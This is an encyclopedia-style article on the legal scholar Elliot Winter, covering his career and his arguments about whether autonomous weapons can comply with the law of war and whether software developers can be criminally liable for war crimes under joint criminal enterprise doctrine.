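# Elliot Winter's career and his work on autonomous weapons and the law of war

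## From Scottish litigator to international law lecturer

Elliot Winter is a Senior Lecturer in International Law at Newcastle University and a former solicitor in Scotland. He mainly studies autonomous weapons, which, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human intervention. His work examines how they fit with international humanitarian law, also called the law of armed conflict, which governs how wars are fought. He has argued that the technology is not yet good enough for anyone to use these weapons lawfully. He thinks some of the developers who write their code can bear criminal responsibility when the weapons are involved in war crimes. He also wants a person to supervise an autonomous weapon for as long as it operates, with the power to intervene.

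### Legal practice and university posts

Winter worked as a litigator before he became an academic. He qualified as a solicitor with the Scottish law firm Harper Macleod LLP, according to *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and the Law of War*, the University of Pittsburgh's notice for a talk he gave there. He appeared in court for the UK and Scottish Governments, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Weapon Systems* (2023), Newcastle Law School's briefing on his research. The school calls him "Dr" in the briefing but doesn't list his degrees, the subject of his doctorate or the year he joined Newcastle.

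The earliest dated record of Winter at the university is a 2018 article, *Autonomous Weapons in Humanitarian Law*, which he signed as a Teaching Fellow. He was a Lecturer when *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principle of Distinction* came out in 2020, and by December 2023 the school was introducing him as a Senior Lecturer. Newcastle Law School's staff list, *Our People*, gives him that rank and the post of Director of Employability, a job concerned with students' prospects after they graduate. American usage makes his rank slightly unclear. His by-line on *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026), a commentary for the legal news service JURIST, is "lecturer (assistant professor)", the same wording he used in an American law review in 2021. Pittsburgh and JURIST have also called him "Professor", which in Britain is a higher rank than his.

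At Newcastle he has taught international humanitarian law, with an emphasis on new military technology, and a course on World Trade Organization law. He was also Director of Undergraduate Programmes when he went to Pittsburgh as a visiting teacher of JD and LL.M. students. He gave a lunchtime talk there on lethal autonomous weapons on Tuesday 24 September, but the University of Pittsburgh did not give the year. That date fell on a Tuesday in both 2019 and 2024, but 2019 is much more likely because Newcastle already listed American teaching among his experience in December 2023.

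He holds a Senior Fellowship of the Higher Education Academy, a British professional award for university teaching. He now mentors colleagues who apply for fellowships and assesses their applications. He has also given legal training to the armed forces. Newcastle Law School credits him with informing UK Government and United Nations policy, and gives as its example the House of Lords inquiry into AI in weapon systems, to which he gave evidence in 2023.

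### International humanitarian law and autonomous weapons

International humanitarian law applies once an armed conflict has begun, and it binds both sides regardless of who was right to fight. Winter explains in the 2018 article that lawyers usually divide it into two branches. The older branch, Hague law, restricts weapons and tactics. In the St Petersburg Declaration of 1868, for instance, a group of states gave up small exploding projectiles, reasoning that disabling enemy soldiers is enough in war and that such projectiles only made their suffering worse. Geneva law came later and protects the victims of war, including civilians and the wounded. Many of the rules are now in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the 1949 Geneva Conventions. The most basic rules are also customary law, so they bind even states that have not joined the treaty.

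Under the rule of distinction, a party to a conflict may aim its attacks at combatants and military objectives, but never at civilians. A related rule forbids attacks on fighters who are hors de combat, or out of the fight, because they have surrendered, been captured, or been disabled by wounds or sickness. This protection applies even if they were lawful targets a minute earlier.

Proportionality applies when the target is lawful but civilians are at risk. It forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The treaty gives no figure for what counts as excessive, but it ties the comparison to the particular attack. Someone who bombs a fuel depot has to weigh the civilian harm against what destroying that depot would achieve, not against the goal of the whole campaign, such as a change of regime. A goal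 that large would make a very high number of deaths look proportionate even for a minor gain.

Courts judge whether an attack was disproportionate from the attacker's position at the time. In *Galić* (2003), the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the information available, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. A commander who gets this badly wrong may face prosecution. The Rome Statute, the treaty behind the International Criminal Court, makes a disproportionate attack a war crime, though it requires the harm to be "clearly excessive" rather than just "excessive".

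Precaution is the duty to take feasible steps to spare civilians, such as checking that a target is what it appears to be and warning of an attack. States must also assess whether international law would prohibit the use of a new weapon while they are still studying or developing it, so the law already applies to autonomous weapons that no army has fielded.

Suppose a drone crew has orders to destroy an enemy fuel depot at the edge of a village. A pilot at a distant base flies the drone and watches through its camera. The pilot sees someone walking towards the tanks with something long in one hand, and the principle of distinction requires the pilot to decide whether this is a guard with a rifle or a farmer with a hoe. Houses stand close by, so someone on the crew's side must also judge proportionality, which means deciding whether destroying the fuel is worth the civilian deaths the blast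 would probably cause. As a precaution, the crew might wait until the street empties or warn the villagers.

If an autonomous weapon replaced the drone, its users would launch it with instructions to find and destroy fuel stores in the district. After launch, software would select the target and start the attack, and no person would look at the figure by the tanks or count the houses. If the guard dropped the rifle and raised both hands, the weapon's sensors and code would have to detect the surrender.

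States have not agreed on a definition of autonomous weapons. Winter adopted the US Department of Defense's 2012 definition, which covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets "without further intervention by a human operator". The International Committee of the Red Cross uses much the same test. In 2017 Britain adopted a far stricter definition, reserving the term for a system "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which no machine then in prospect came near to meeting. Winter objected that the British wording left the government free to develop weapons that pick their own targets while denying that they were autonomous.

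The American test, by contrast, covers much old equipment. Winter concedes that even a landmine could be said to meet it, and sentry guns and missile interceptors already repel incoming targets without a person's approval. He is concerned with machines that are more mobile, more advanced and built for attack. He does not think any weapon is completely autonomous, since each depends on people to program it, scout for it or support it in the field. An autonomous weapon differs from a piloted drone in that no human takes a direct part in operating it.

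### Publications from 2018 to 2026

Winter published his first article on autonomous weapons on 1 August 2018, in the *Groningen Journal of International Law*. He began with a puzzle from moral philosophy. In Philippa Foot's classic version, the driver of a runaway tram must choose between a track where five men are working and another where there is only one, and anyone on the chosen track will die. The makers of self-driving cars faced a practical form of this problem, and an expert commission in Germany had produced rules that let them program a car to reduce the number of people injured in an unavoidable crash. Winter asked whether a similar approach could help a weapon apply proportionality, drawing on the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, who judged actions by the balance of pleasure over pain. He expected the major military powers to deploy autonomous weapons whatever their critics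 wanted. With no outright ban in sight, he thought tougher standards for the machines were perhaps the best compromise.

Winter acknowledged that a weapon has to tell targets from non-targets before it can weigh any harm, but he left distinction for "another article". In that article, published in the *International and Comparative Law Quarterly* in October 2020, he concluded that using autonomous weapons built on current technology would be unlawful. He also published a study of precaution in the *Military Law and the Law of War Review* that year, so by the end of 2020 he had written an article on each of the three rules.

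That year he also addressed a more general question of legal theory in *Pillars not Principles*, published in the *Journal of Conflict and Security Law*. Military necessity is the idea that a state at war may do what it needs to, within the law, to defeat its enemy, and humanity is the idea that it should inflict no suffering beyond what that requires. Military manuals and textbooks often list both as principles of international humanitarian law, alongside distinction and proportionality. Winter argues that they underlie the law but are not themselves principles of it.

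Specialists have never agreed on how to describe humanity and necessity, as a contributor to the Lieber Institute's *In Honor of Françoise Hampson* points out. One leading scholar, Yoram Dinstein, calls them "driving forces", which is close to Winter's view. Another, Marco Sassòli, includes them among the principles that inspire and support the existing rules. Winter and Sassòli may disagree less than their labels suggest, since both think humanity and necessity underlie the rules. But the label could matter to someone who wants to challenge a weapon. If humanity has legal force of its own, a lawyer might object to a weapon simply because it is inhumane, but if it is only a foundation, the lawyer has to name a rule that the weapon would break. In his articles on autonomous weapons, Winter takes the more demanding approach of assessing them against specific rules.

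Winter (2021) called his next article, *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons*, "something of a departure". He had previously asked whether the use of an autonomous weapon would comply with the law. Now he asked who should answer for it in a criminal court if it did not, and focused on software developers. His reason was that the value of a legal rule depends at least partly on whether anyone can enforce it, and people who foresee no clear consequences for breaking the law may feel free to deploy machines that cannot comply with it. The *University of Pittsburgh Law Review* published the article, probably two years after his visit there. In 2022 he returned to compliance with *The Compatibility of Autonomous Weapons with the Principles of International Humanitarian Law*, again in the *Journal of Conflict and Security Law*.

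Winter also writes about subjects other than autonomous weapons. One of his commentaries on JURIST's site discusses the Ukrainians who rose up in the first days of the Russian invasion, a form of mass civilian resistance that international humanitarian law treats as a separate category, the *levée en masse*. In a three-part series, he opposed Britain's proposed handover of the Chagos Archipelago, in the Indian Ocean, to Mauritius. He considered the handover a strategic blow to Western security and thought international law did not require it.

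He returned to autonomous weapons in July 2026 with the JURIST commentary, in which he argues for human supervision throughout a weapon's operation. In his first article, in 2018, he wrote that nobody had yet completed an "offensive" autonomous weapon. He gave Taranis, a combat aircraft under development at BAE Systems, and Atlas, a humanoid robot from Boston Dynamics, as examples of what might come. In 2026 he could point to the Bullfrog, which the US Marine Corps had selected that July. It detects and tracks aerial threats such as drones and automatically aims firearms at them. The Bullfrog is still closer to the missile interceptors he set aside in 2018 than to a weapon that must distinguish a guard from a farmer.

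## Can an autonomous weapon obey the law of war?

Winter answered this question most directly in his 2020 article on distinction, where he argued that autonomous weapons could not obey the law of war because machines still lacked the judgement to tell lawful targets from unlawful ones. He rejected definitions that require human-like understanding, such as the British one, because they would leave most real weapons unregulated. He kept the broader American definition, but it gives his critics grounds to object because it also covers missile interceptors.

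### Observation, recognition and judgement

Winter breaks distinction down into three skills: observing the scene, recognising the people and objects in it, and judging whether the law allows an attack on them. In the example of the fuel depot, a camera that picks out a figure by the tanks is observing, and software that labels the figure as a man with a rifle is recognising. But it takes judgement to decide whether he is a guard, a farmer who keeps a gun to protect against thieves, or a guard who is about to surrender.

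Winter thought machines were already good at observation. One of his examples was Exyn Technologies, whose drones fly themselves through mines and map them as they go. Trabucco and Heller borrow the example in *Beyond the Ban*, an article against prohibiting autonomous weapons. They note that the system combines cameras, radar and lidar (which measures distance with laser light) and can detect "even dangling wires".

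Winter compared a machine that classified 94.78% of images correctly with humans, who scored between 94% and 94.9%. He wrote that machines may now surpass people at observing and recognising, but this score is within the human range, so it shows only that machines had matched people at classification. Classifying pictures is also easier than classifying people who don't want to be identified. Winter discusses the Russian troops who appeared in Crimea in 2014 without insignia. Software trained to look for national markings would have found none on them.

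His evidence on judgement came from a program that taught itself to play Atari video games, another that mastered the board game Go, and a Danish system that spots weeds for farmers. All three make choices, some of them very good. But each works in a narrow setting with a fixed aim, such as a higher score or a field without weeds. The Danish system also identifies plants whose status as weeds stays the same, whereas a soldier's legal status can change in a second.

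Winter's argument depends on cases of that kind. A soldier who surrenders may look exactly as he did a moment earlier, yet attacking him is now unlawful. Civilians, conversely, lose their protection for as long as they take a direct part in hostilities. Winter cites the International Committee of the Red Cross's 2009 guidance, under which an act counts as direct participation only if it is likely to do enough harm, causes that harm directly, and is meant to help one side against the other. Someone who phones a mortar crew with a patrol's position may well meet all three conditions, while someone phoning a cousin from the same doorway meets none, though the two would look the same on camera.

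He therefore concluded that using autonomous weapons would be unlawful at "current levels of technological sophistication". He considered the same three skills in his 2022 article on the principles of international humanitarian law. Trabucco and Heller quote the article's finding that machine judgement "still appears to be lagging behind that of humans".

Winter is a fairly moderate critic. The roboticist Noel Sharkey, whom Trabucco and Heller use as their main example of a pessimist, doubts that a machine's sensors can do much more than identify something as human. Sharkey also says the law has no definition of a civilian that a programmer could turn into code, and he thinks the common sense needed to tell civilians from combatants may be beyond computation. Winter accepts that machines detect and classify objects well. He objects that they lack one skill, and he ties that objection to a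 date.

### Proportionality as a calculation

Two years earlier, Winter had been more hopeful about proportionality, giving a tentative "yes" to the question of whether a machine without human intelligence could apply it. He reasoned that making a judgement differs from applying one. People would decide beforehand how much each kind of gain and harm should count, and the weapon would only do the calculation.

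Winter follows Bentham in adding up the effects on everyone concerned, but replaces pleasure with military gain and pain with civilian harm. The weapon's designers must first decide which effects to include. Death, injury and damage to property clearly count as harm, but psychological harm is disputed. By default, Winter would include everything, because leaving effects out would distort the result.

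They must then decide how broadly to count military advantage. The advantage of destroying a tank could be the lives and property that tank would otherwise have destroyed. Britain, Canada and many other states prefer to count the advantage of the attack or operation as a whole, which might be the destruction of an entire base. Winter accepts this broader view, but only if states count harm just as broadly, including long-term effects on civilians' health. He calls their strong reluctance to do so perverse.

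Gain and harm also need a common unit. Winter follows the legal scholars Michael Newton and Larry May, who suggest expressing military gain as lives saved, so that planners can set it against lives lost. Counting lives doesn't settle how to compare one death with a dozen serious injuries, so he turns to Bentham's list of what makes a pleasure or pain larger or smaller, which includes its intensity, duration, certainty and the number of people it affects. On a simple reading, a strike with an 80% chance of saving ten soldiers would count as eight lives saved. Winter replies to those who find this crude that governments already put figures on life. The US Department of Transportation, for example, valued a statistical life at $9.6 million in 2016. He thinks a group of lawyers, ethicists and officers working calmly in peacetime could choose better values than a frightened soldier.

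Winter's calculation forbids an attack as soon as harm outweighs gain, however, while the law forbids one only if the harm is excessive. His test is probably stricter, which he might not mind, since he wanted tougher standards for machines. It is harder to see how values fixed in peacetime could stay accurate during a war. A fuel depot is worth far more the night before an offensive than a week after it, so someone would have to notice when its value changed.

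The calculation also requires a count of the civilians at risk, so the weapon must first distinguish civilians from combatants. For the weapons of 2020, his "no" on distinction therefore removed most of the practical value of the earlier "yes".

The two articles are also hard to reconcile. If people can settle the values for proportionality in advance, they might be able to settle much of distinction in advance too, by limiting where a weapon may go and what it may hit. Several of Winter's opponents make similar arguments. Martin (2025), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Proportionality*, raises the possibility that the law itself may need to change. He thinks scholars have neglected this while arguing over whether machines can comply with the existing rules.

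### Whether the rule binds the weapon or its user

In *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, Schmitt (2013) replied to a Human Rights Watch report that called for a ban on fully autonomous weapons. He accused the organisation of confusing weapons that are unlawful in themselves with unlawful uses of lawful weapons. Biological weapons, for example, are unlawful even against enemy soldiers, while a rifle is a lawful weapon even though shooting a civilian with it is a crime. Schmitt accepted that some conceivable autonomous weapons might be unlawful in themselves, but he thought lawyers had to judge each weapon and each use of it individually.

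Winter doesn't quite make the mistake Schmitt describes, because his conclusion is about use. But it covers autonomous weapons in general, and Schmitt would want to know which weapon Winter means and where someone proposes to use it.

The philosopher Nathan Wood (2025) takes the objection further in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, published in the *Texas National Security Review*. He argues that critics have misunderstood the rule. He lists Winter among them, though he also cites Winter's article as evidence that machines can already recognise uniforms. In Wood's view, international humanitarian law places duties "on belligerents, not their equipment". A bomb can't tell combatants from civilians, but nobody calls it unlawful for that reason, since the people who drop it are responsible for making the distinction.

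Wood tests this with the example of an enemy command centre in a city. Between five and ten civilians usually work inside, and he supposes the target is important enough to justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A precision-guided bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would go in and shoot people who wore combat dress or carried weapons, but it would mistake some mops for rifles and some telephone receivers for pistols, and so kill three to five civilians. Wood concludes that if the bomb is lawful, the drone must be too. In fact the attacker would have to choose the drone, because the duty of precaution, the subject of one of Winter's 2020 articles, requires the means that harms civilians least.

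An obvious objection is that the bomb kills the cleaner by accident, while the drone picks the cleaner out and shoots. Wood answers that a drone carries out a process, as a guided missile does, and that it isn't an agent and can't "attack" anyone in the legal sense. In Wood's view, the only attack is the one the commander launched against the command centre.

Wood is right that the duty falls on people, but his example is easier than the cases that worry Winter, because a person had already chosen the building and knew roughly who was inside. If a commander sends a weapon to search a whole district for enemy fighters, no person has chosen the targets. Under Wood's reasoning, every resident shot by mistake could count as incidental to an attack on the fighters. Proportionality would still limit the deaths, but distinction would give residents very little protection.

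The Protocol also forbids weapons that "cannot be directed at a specific military objective", so a weapon's abilities matter in law. Wood himself says commanders must know what a system does reliably and what it does badly. If the weapon searches for people, they must know how well it observes, recognises and judges. Winter's three skills then become a test of what the commander can reasonably expect from the weapon, and a weapon could still fail that test.

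### Comparison with real soldiers

Trabucco and Heller accept the three skills Winter sets out but object that people in the debate rarely ask how well human soldiers perform. In the 1991 Gulf War, friendly fire accounted for 24% of American casualties and destroyed 27 of the 35 American armoured vehicles lost. In Afghanistan, human misidentification caused nearly half of all civilian casualties. Noise, heat, lack of sleep and fear make soldiers worse at identifying what they see. Experiments have also found that people holding a gun are more likely to think others are holding one.

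They describe a group of women and girls in Afghanistan who were cutting grass with metal sickles and carrying it in their headscarves. American soldiers had come under attack in the area before. Seeing no one in a headscarf, the soldiers took the group for men. They also took the sickles for guns and opened fire, killing one and injuring four, all aged between six and seventeen. A machine would not have been tired or afraid, and carrying a weapon would not have made it mistake other objects for weapons.

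This is a serious problem for anyone who holds machines to the standard of a perfect soldier. The legal test is what a reasonable person could have known in the circumstances. If machines made fewer mistakes than soldiers, insisting on soldiers would mean accepting more civilian deaths.

But the record of human error doesn't show that machines would do better. Wood's imagined drone mistakes a mop for a rifle, much as the soldiers mistook sickles for guns. Trabucco and Heller concede that recognition software struggles in dense cities and that judgement may be the hardest skill of all. They call their own comparison impressionistic, and they want researchers to break each legal rule into mental tasks, measure soldiers and machines on every task, and estimate how far each could improve. Nobody had made such a comparison systematically when they wrote.

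### Surrender, wounds and narrow settings

Both replies to Winter argue that recognising surrender takes less judgement than he supposes. The Protocol protects a soldier who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", and Wood points out that this doesn't require the other side to read minds. Soldiers lay down their weapons and raise their hands, or show a white flag, and pilots waggle their aircraft's wings. Software can learn these patterns, and Wood says some weapons already recognise them. A soldier who gives up inwardly but makes no sign isn't yet protected, so Winter's soldier is a hard case only if the sign is faint or unusual.

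The wounded are a harder case, because an unconscious soldier expresses nothing, yet the law protects anyone who "should be recognized" as out of the fight. Wood replies that what should be recognized depends on what the attacker can see. Infantry clearing a trench can hear screams and look at the person in front of them, while a pilot in a fast jet can't, so the law requires less of the pilot. An autonomous weapon's duties would likewise depend on its distance and its sensors. This describes the law accurately, but it could leave the wounded less protected, since an army could reduce its legal duties by sending a machine that detects less. The duty to take feasible precautions ought to limit this somewhat.

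Civilians who join the fighting are an even harder problem. Wood accepts that in a civil war, when nobody is shooting, a machine will often be unable to tell fighters from residents, but he says the same of soldiers. He proposes that the machine hold fire until someone uses a weapon in a way that makes them a lawful target. It would treat lookouts and people on telephones as civilians unless it had conclusive evidence against them. Trabucco and Heller adopt a similar proposal from Sassòli, to let a weapon attack only categories of target that are unquestionably lawful. They admit that this would make the weapon less useful.

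Using an autonomous weapon in a narrow enough setting can remove most of the need for judgement. Schmitt expected these weapons to attack only targets that met specified criteria, within an area chosen by people. Wood observes that most existing systems are built to destroy equipment. A missile flying at a warship is hostile by definition, and a combat vessel has no close civilian equivalent. An anti-tank weapon might confuse a tank with a bulldozer, but a commander who knows this can avoid using it near building sites.

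The ICRC (2026), which wants new binding rules, describes present practice similarly. Armies already use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, generally where civilians are absent and often under human supervision. The ICRC also warns that armies are loosening the limits on where they use these weapons and what they target.

Winter's conclusion is therefore too broad if it covers everything in the definition he adopted. A missile interceptor at sea doesn't need to detect whether anyone is surrendering. His argument is much stronger for mobile machines built for attack, especially weapons that hunt people where civilians live. Schmitt and Wood show that a commander could lawfully use some autonomous weapons in other settings, but neither shows that the machines of 2020 could be trusted around civilians.

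### The forecast of 2062

How long Winter's conclusion holds depends on how fast the technology improves. In 2018, he cited a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom that asked hundreds of AI experts when they expected high-level machine intelligence. The median answers were 2022 for a 10% chance, 2040 for a 50% chance and 2075 for a 90% chance. Winter took this to mean that advanced robot cognition was at least twenty years away. In the 2020 article, he cited the survey again but called 2062 a sound estimate for human-level AI. That year, which is also in the title of a book by the computer scientist Toby Walsh, is 22 years later than the survey's median date for a 50% chance.

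By late 2026, the date of 2062 looked much too late. AI systems were proving famous mathematical conjectures and finishing software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. Some forecasters expected AI to match the best human experts by about 2030, and some who expected it to take longer still gave dates around 2040. Winter's account of machine judgement, based on examples involving Atari, Go and weeds, no longer describes what AI can do.

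That doesn't make the weapons lawful. A system that proves a theorem works from an exact statement and can check each step. A weapon may have only a few seconds, a small onboard computer and a partial view through smoke, and the people in view may be trying to deceive it. Success at proving theorems is therefore weak evidence of how often a machine would fire on someone who was surrendering. Trials of the weapon itself would be better evidence, if they were held in the terrain and weather where an army meant to use it and included wounded soldiers, armed residents and people surrendering in awkward ways.

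A weapon needs only the judgement that its mission requires, which may be almost none at sea and a great deal in a village, so human-level AI was also the wrong milestone. Some weapons could pass Winter's test long before any machine matched people in general, and a machine better than people at most things could still fail it in a crowded street. His legal premise that telling people apart in such places takes judgement doesn't change as machines improve, but his factual premise about what machines can do was a finding about 2020, and a state that wants to field a new weapon has to re-examine it in its legal review.

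## Can programmers be guilty of war crimes?

An autonomous weapon that kills villagers by mistake cannot stand trial, and the officer who launched it may honestly have expected it to work. Lawyers call it a responsibility gap when a weapon does what would be a war crime but no one is criminally liable. In his 2021 article, Winter tries to narrow this gap by looking at programmers. He thinks criminal responsibility should shift to them as they gain influence over targeting and soldiers and commanders lose it.

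### The charges Winter sets aside

A programmer who deliberately wrote code to kill civilians would be guilty of a war crime under the ordinary rules. Winter expects this to be rare, because programmers have little to gain from it and their teammates would probably notice. The law also punishes people who commit a crime through someone else, such as a programmer who secretly alters a weapon that an unsuspecting soldier then uses. But the programmer must still want the crime to happen.

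Aiding and abetting looks more promising, since a supplier may help with a crime without wanting it. The legal scholars Tim McFarland and Tim McCormack had compared weapons developers with the suppliers of Zyklon B gas to the Nazis. Winter rejects the comparison, relying on *Tadić* (1999). The appeal judges in that case, at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY), described aiders and abettors as people whose acts are "specifically directed" at assisting a particular crime, and few programmers direct their work at any crime.

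By the time Winter wrote, the tribunal's appeal judges had refused in *Šainović* (2014) to treat specific direction as part of the offence, according to SENSE Center's *Joint Criminal Enterprise Confirmed, Slightly Milder Sentences*, a news report on the judgment. A prosecutor would still have to show that the programmer knew the code would help someone commit a crime, which would usually be hard. The Rome Statute is stricter and covers only those who help "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime. Winter's conclusion is therefore better supported at the International Criminal Court than at the tribunal whose case he cites.

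### Joint criminal enterprise III

Winter turns instead to joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine the ICTY developed for crimes that people commit in groups. Its basic form covers those who share the intention to commit the planned crime. Joint criminal enterprise III also makes a participant in a criminal plan liable for a foreseeable crime that another participant commits outside the plan.

The tribunal applied it to Milomir Stakić, a politician who led the wartime authority in the Bosnian town of Prijedor and took part in a campaign to drive out Muslims and Croats. The authority had used a platoon of mostly convicted criminals to escort Muslim prisoners. The judges reasoned that anyone in Stakić's position who knew this had accepted that the prisoners would probably be seriously harmed or even die.

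From *Stakić* and similar cases, Winter draws five criteria:

1. The accused shared a common purpose with others, and that purpose was a crime or involved one.
2. Another member of the group committed a crime outside that purpose.
3. A reasonable person in the accused's position would have foreseen the further crime as a natural consequence of the plan.
4. The accused personally knew that the further crime was possible.
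5. The accused did something to further the common purpose.

Acts that are lawful in themselves, such as writing software, can satisfy the last criterion. The judges disagreed about how much the accused must contribute. In *Mpambara* (2006), the tribunal for Rwanda accepted any contribution, however small, but Winter prefers the later view of the tribunal for the former Yugoslavia in *Milutinović* (2009) that the contribution should at least be significant. A leader's approving silence may be enough, but a programmer whom the army could easily replace would have to make a positive contribution.

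Winter sorts programmers by employer to decide who belongs to the group and what they could foresee. Military programmers wear a uniform, answer to a chain of command and probably know what an operation is for, so he wants courts to presume that they foresee the risk of war crimes. He wants the opposite presumption for commercial programmers, who may write an energy-saving tool for customers worldwide, though a prosecutor could rebut it with evidence. He proposes no presumption for defence contractors because their positions vary. A BAE Systems programmer on secondment to the Ministry of Defence may know nearly as much as an officer, while other contractors know far less.

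To assess whether a programmer was personally aware of the danger, Winter looks at what they wrote. He distinguishes critical code, which controls functions that can kill or injure, such as selecting targets, from non-critical code, which does jobs like navigation or fuel monitoring. Someone who spends months teaching software to recognise uniforms will learn when it fails, so a court could more easily infer that they knew the danger.

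Defence lawyers might argue that nobody can foresee what an autonomous weapon will do, but Winter suggests that machine learning could make weapons more predictable than soldiers. He cites AlphaGo, which won 99.8% of its games against other Go programs and played conservatively. But a winning record shows skill rather than predictability, and Go, unlike war, has fixed rules that no opponent can break. Winter gives a better answer in a brief aside, noting that a weapon's instability could itself be a foreseeable risk.

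It would also be hard to prove who did what, since hundreds of people may write parts of a weapon's software, sometimes in different countries and for different uses. Winter proposes that weapons carry recorders like an aircraft's black box, and that states and companies keep lists of contributors. He thinks states might accept this if they all did it together. The lists would help a court find out who wrote a faulty component, but not what that person knew about it.

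### A programmer in a campaign of expulsion

Suppose an army plans to drive the civilians of one ethnic group out of a valley. Its leaders want to frighten people into leaving, not to kill them, and they send autonomous weapons to fight armed resistance. An army programmer who knows of the plan and supports it writes the software that recognises armed fighters. In tests, the software sometimes mistakes walking sticks for rifles. The programmer reports this to the commander, who uses the weapons anyway, and one kills a family walking out of the valley.

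Expelling the civilians is a crime, and the programmer belongs to the group that set out to do it, so there is a criminal common purpose. The killings were not part of the plan, but the commander may be guilty of them for recklessly using a weapon with a known fault among civilians. A reasonable person would foresee deaths when armed machines help to clear villages, and under Winter's presumption the prosecutor wouldn't have to prove this. The test results show that the programmer personally knew of the risk. The recognition software also contributed significantly to the campaign. A court that accepted the doctrine could therefore convict the programmer of the killings.

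If the campaign is lawful and directed against enemy soldiers, the case fails at the first criterion because there is no criminal purpose for the programmer to share. This is true even if the code, the fault and the deaths are the same and the programmer knows just as much about the walking sticks.

If the army is expelling civilians but the programmer wrote only the navigation code, Winter would expect the case to fail on the personal awareness requirement. This is less certain than he suggests, because the judges inferred Stakić's awareness from what he knew about the operation. A navigation programmer who knew that armed machines were clearing villages could foresee deaths even if they knew nothing about the recognition software. Whether someone wrote critical or non-critical code helps show what they knew about a weapon's faults, but it doesn't establish what they knew about the plan.

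A commercial supplier that sold the army a general image-recognition package would escape liability based on common purpose because it never joined the group. Winter's presumption about foreseeability would also protect the supplier.

### The need for a criminal plan and a guilty commander

Lawful campaigns are the most difficult case for Winter. He insists that the common purpose must be "inherently illegal", and that a lawful plan that goes wrong is not enough. Yet he says military programmers' shared purpose will probably be to "prepare to engage enemy forces in a conflict of some sort". International humanitarian law allows armies to fight enemy forces, so this purpose does not meet his own requirement.

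His suggestion that the purpose could be an unlawful invasion has a similar difficulty. Under an appeal judgment quoted by Case Matrix Network, an online guide to international criminal law, the purpose must involve a crime in the tribunal's statute. The ICTY's statute did not include the crime of aggression.

*Tadić* also required that the accused intend to take part in and further the group's criminal purpose. Winter doesn't list this intention separately. His discussion of uniforms and secondments deals mainly with how closely a programmer works with the army, but a programmer can work closely with officers without sharing or even knowing their criminal plans.

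Winter accepts that the programmer's liability also depends on the prosecutor first proving a crime by the commander or whoever else used the weapon. But he says this further crime could happen "by design or by accident". If it was a pure accident, the commander has committed no war crime, so the programmer is not liable either.

Suppose the programmer had hidden the test results, so that the commander had no reason to doubt the weapon. The programmer would be more to blame than before, but would escape liability under joint criminal enterprise III because the commander was innocent. The doctrine can only extend guilt from one person to another, so it cannot close a responsibility gap, which arises when nobody is guilty.

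Winter also wrongly says that the appeal judges in *Stakić* rejected the basic form of joint criminal enterprise. The trial judges had doubts about the doctrine and replaced it with their own theory, "co-perpetratorship", according to *Co-perpetratorship*, an entry in the case-law database of the IRMCT, the ICTY's successor. The appeal judges objected to this theory because it was new to the tribunal's case law. Case Matrix Network quotes their judgment as recognising three categories of joint criminal enterprise.

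This correction makes his proposal look narrower. The programmer who supports the expulsion is already guilty of it under the basic form, and joint criminal enterprise III only adds guilt for the killings. That could greatly increase the programmer's sentence, but it doesn't make programmers liable if they never joined a criminal plan.

### Amoroso, Badar and the fairness of the doctrine

Daniele Amoroso, who has written with Benedetta Giordano about blame for autonomous weapons, says the doctrine comes "very close to a criterion of 'guilt by association'" and objects that it can punish people for lawful acts. Amoroso also points out that international humanitarian law lets soldiers accept some risk to civilians, so accepting such a risk can't by itself make a programmer a criminal.

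Winter replies that awareness of the risk is only one of the criteria, and that the common purpose and the decision to carry on also help show that the accused is to blame. This is a good reply if the purpose is criminal. If the purpose is just to fight the enemy, the programmer has only done lawful work with a known risk, and Amoroso is right. Winter adds that international law has punished too few people, noting that the International Criminal Court has only ten convictions. That may be a reason to prosecute more often, but it doesn't show that the additional people he wants to prosecute deserve punishment.

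Badar (2006), in a note on the *Stakić* judgments, objected to the low mental standard for joint criminal enterprise III. The accused need only know that the crime might happen, while an aider and abettor must know that the main offender has the state of mind the crime requires. The aider therefore has a better chance of acquittal. Winter finds this unremarkable because he considers aiding and abetting the more serious charge. He compares it with murder, which is harder to prove than negligent driving.

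But the tribunal treated aiding and abetting as less serious than joint criminal enterprise. In *Vasiljević* (2004), its appeal judges said that aiding and abetting "generally warrants lower sentences than responsibility as a co-perpetrator", in a passage quoted by Case Matrix Network. They found Vasiljević liable as an aider and abettor rather than as a participant in a joint criminal enterprise, and cut his sentence from 20 years to 15. Courthouse News, reporting a later appeal against two Serbian security officials, Stanišić and Simatović, also called aiding and abetting "a lower level of accountability". Winter's comparison therefore supports Badar, since joint criminal enterprise usually brings the heavier sentence but is easier to prove.

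### Which courts accept it

The tribunals for the former Yugoslavia, Rwanda and Sierra Leone all used joint criminal enterprise III. In *Đorđević* (2014), the Yugoslavia tribunal's appeal judges found no convincing reason to abandon it. Winter acknowledges that the International Criminal Court has never applied it, but he hopes that showing its usefulness will help it gain full acceptance as customary law.

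His article doesn't discuss two decisions that make this less likely. In May 2010, judges at the Cambodia tribunal, which tried leaders of the Khmer Rouge, held that joint criminal enterprise III was not part of customary law in the 1970s, when the crimes took place. They accepted the other two forms of joint criminal enterprise but found that the post-war cases behind *Tadić* didn't adequately support the third. Scharf and Bazzy (2026) note in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes* that the tribunal's higher chambers took the same view. The 2010 ruling doesn't directly decide what the law is today.

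English law used to have a similar rule. Someone who joined in one crime and foresaw that a partner might commit another could be guilty of both. In *R v Jogee* (2016), the UK Supreme Court decided that the courts had been wrong to adopt this rule in the 1980s. Foreseeing the second crime is now only evidence that the accused intended to assist or encourage it. The decision doesn't bind international judges, but it removes one national example they could have cited in the doctrine's favour.

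The tribunals that used joint criminal enterprise III dealt with particular past conflicts. To try a programmer for a future war crime under this doctrine, prosecutors would need a new tribunal, a willing national court or a change in the International Criminal Court's position.

### Other ways to assign responsibility

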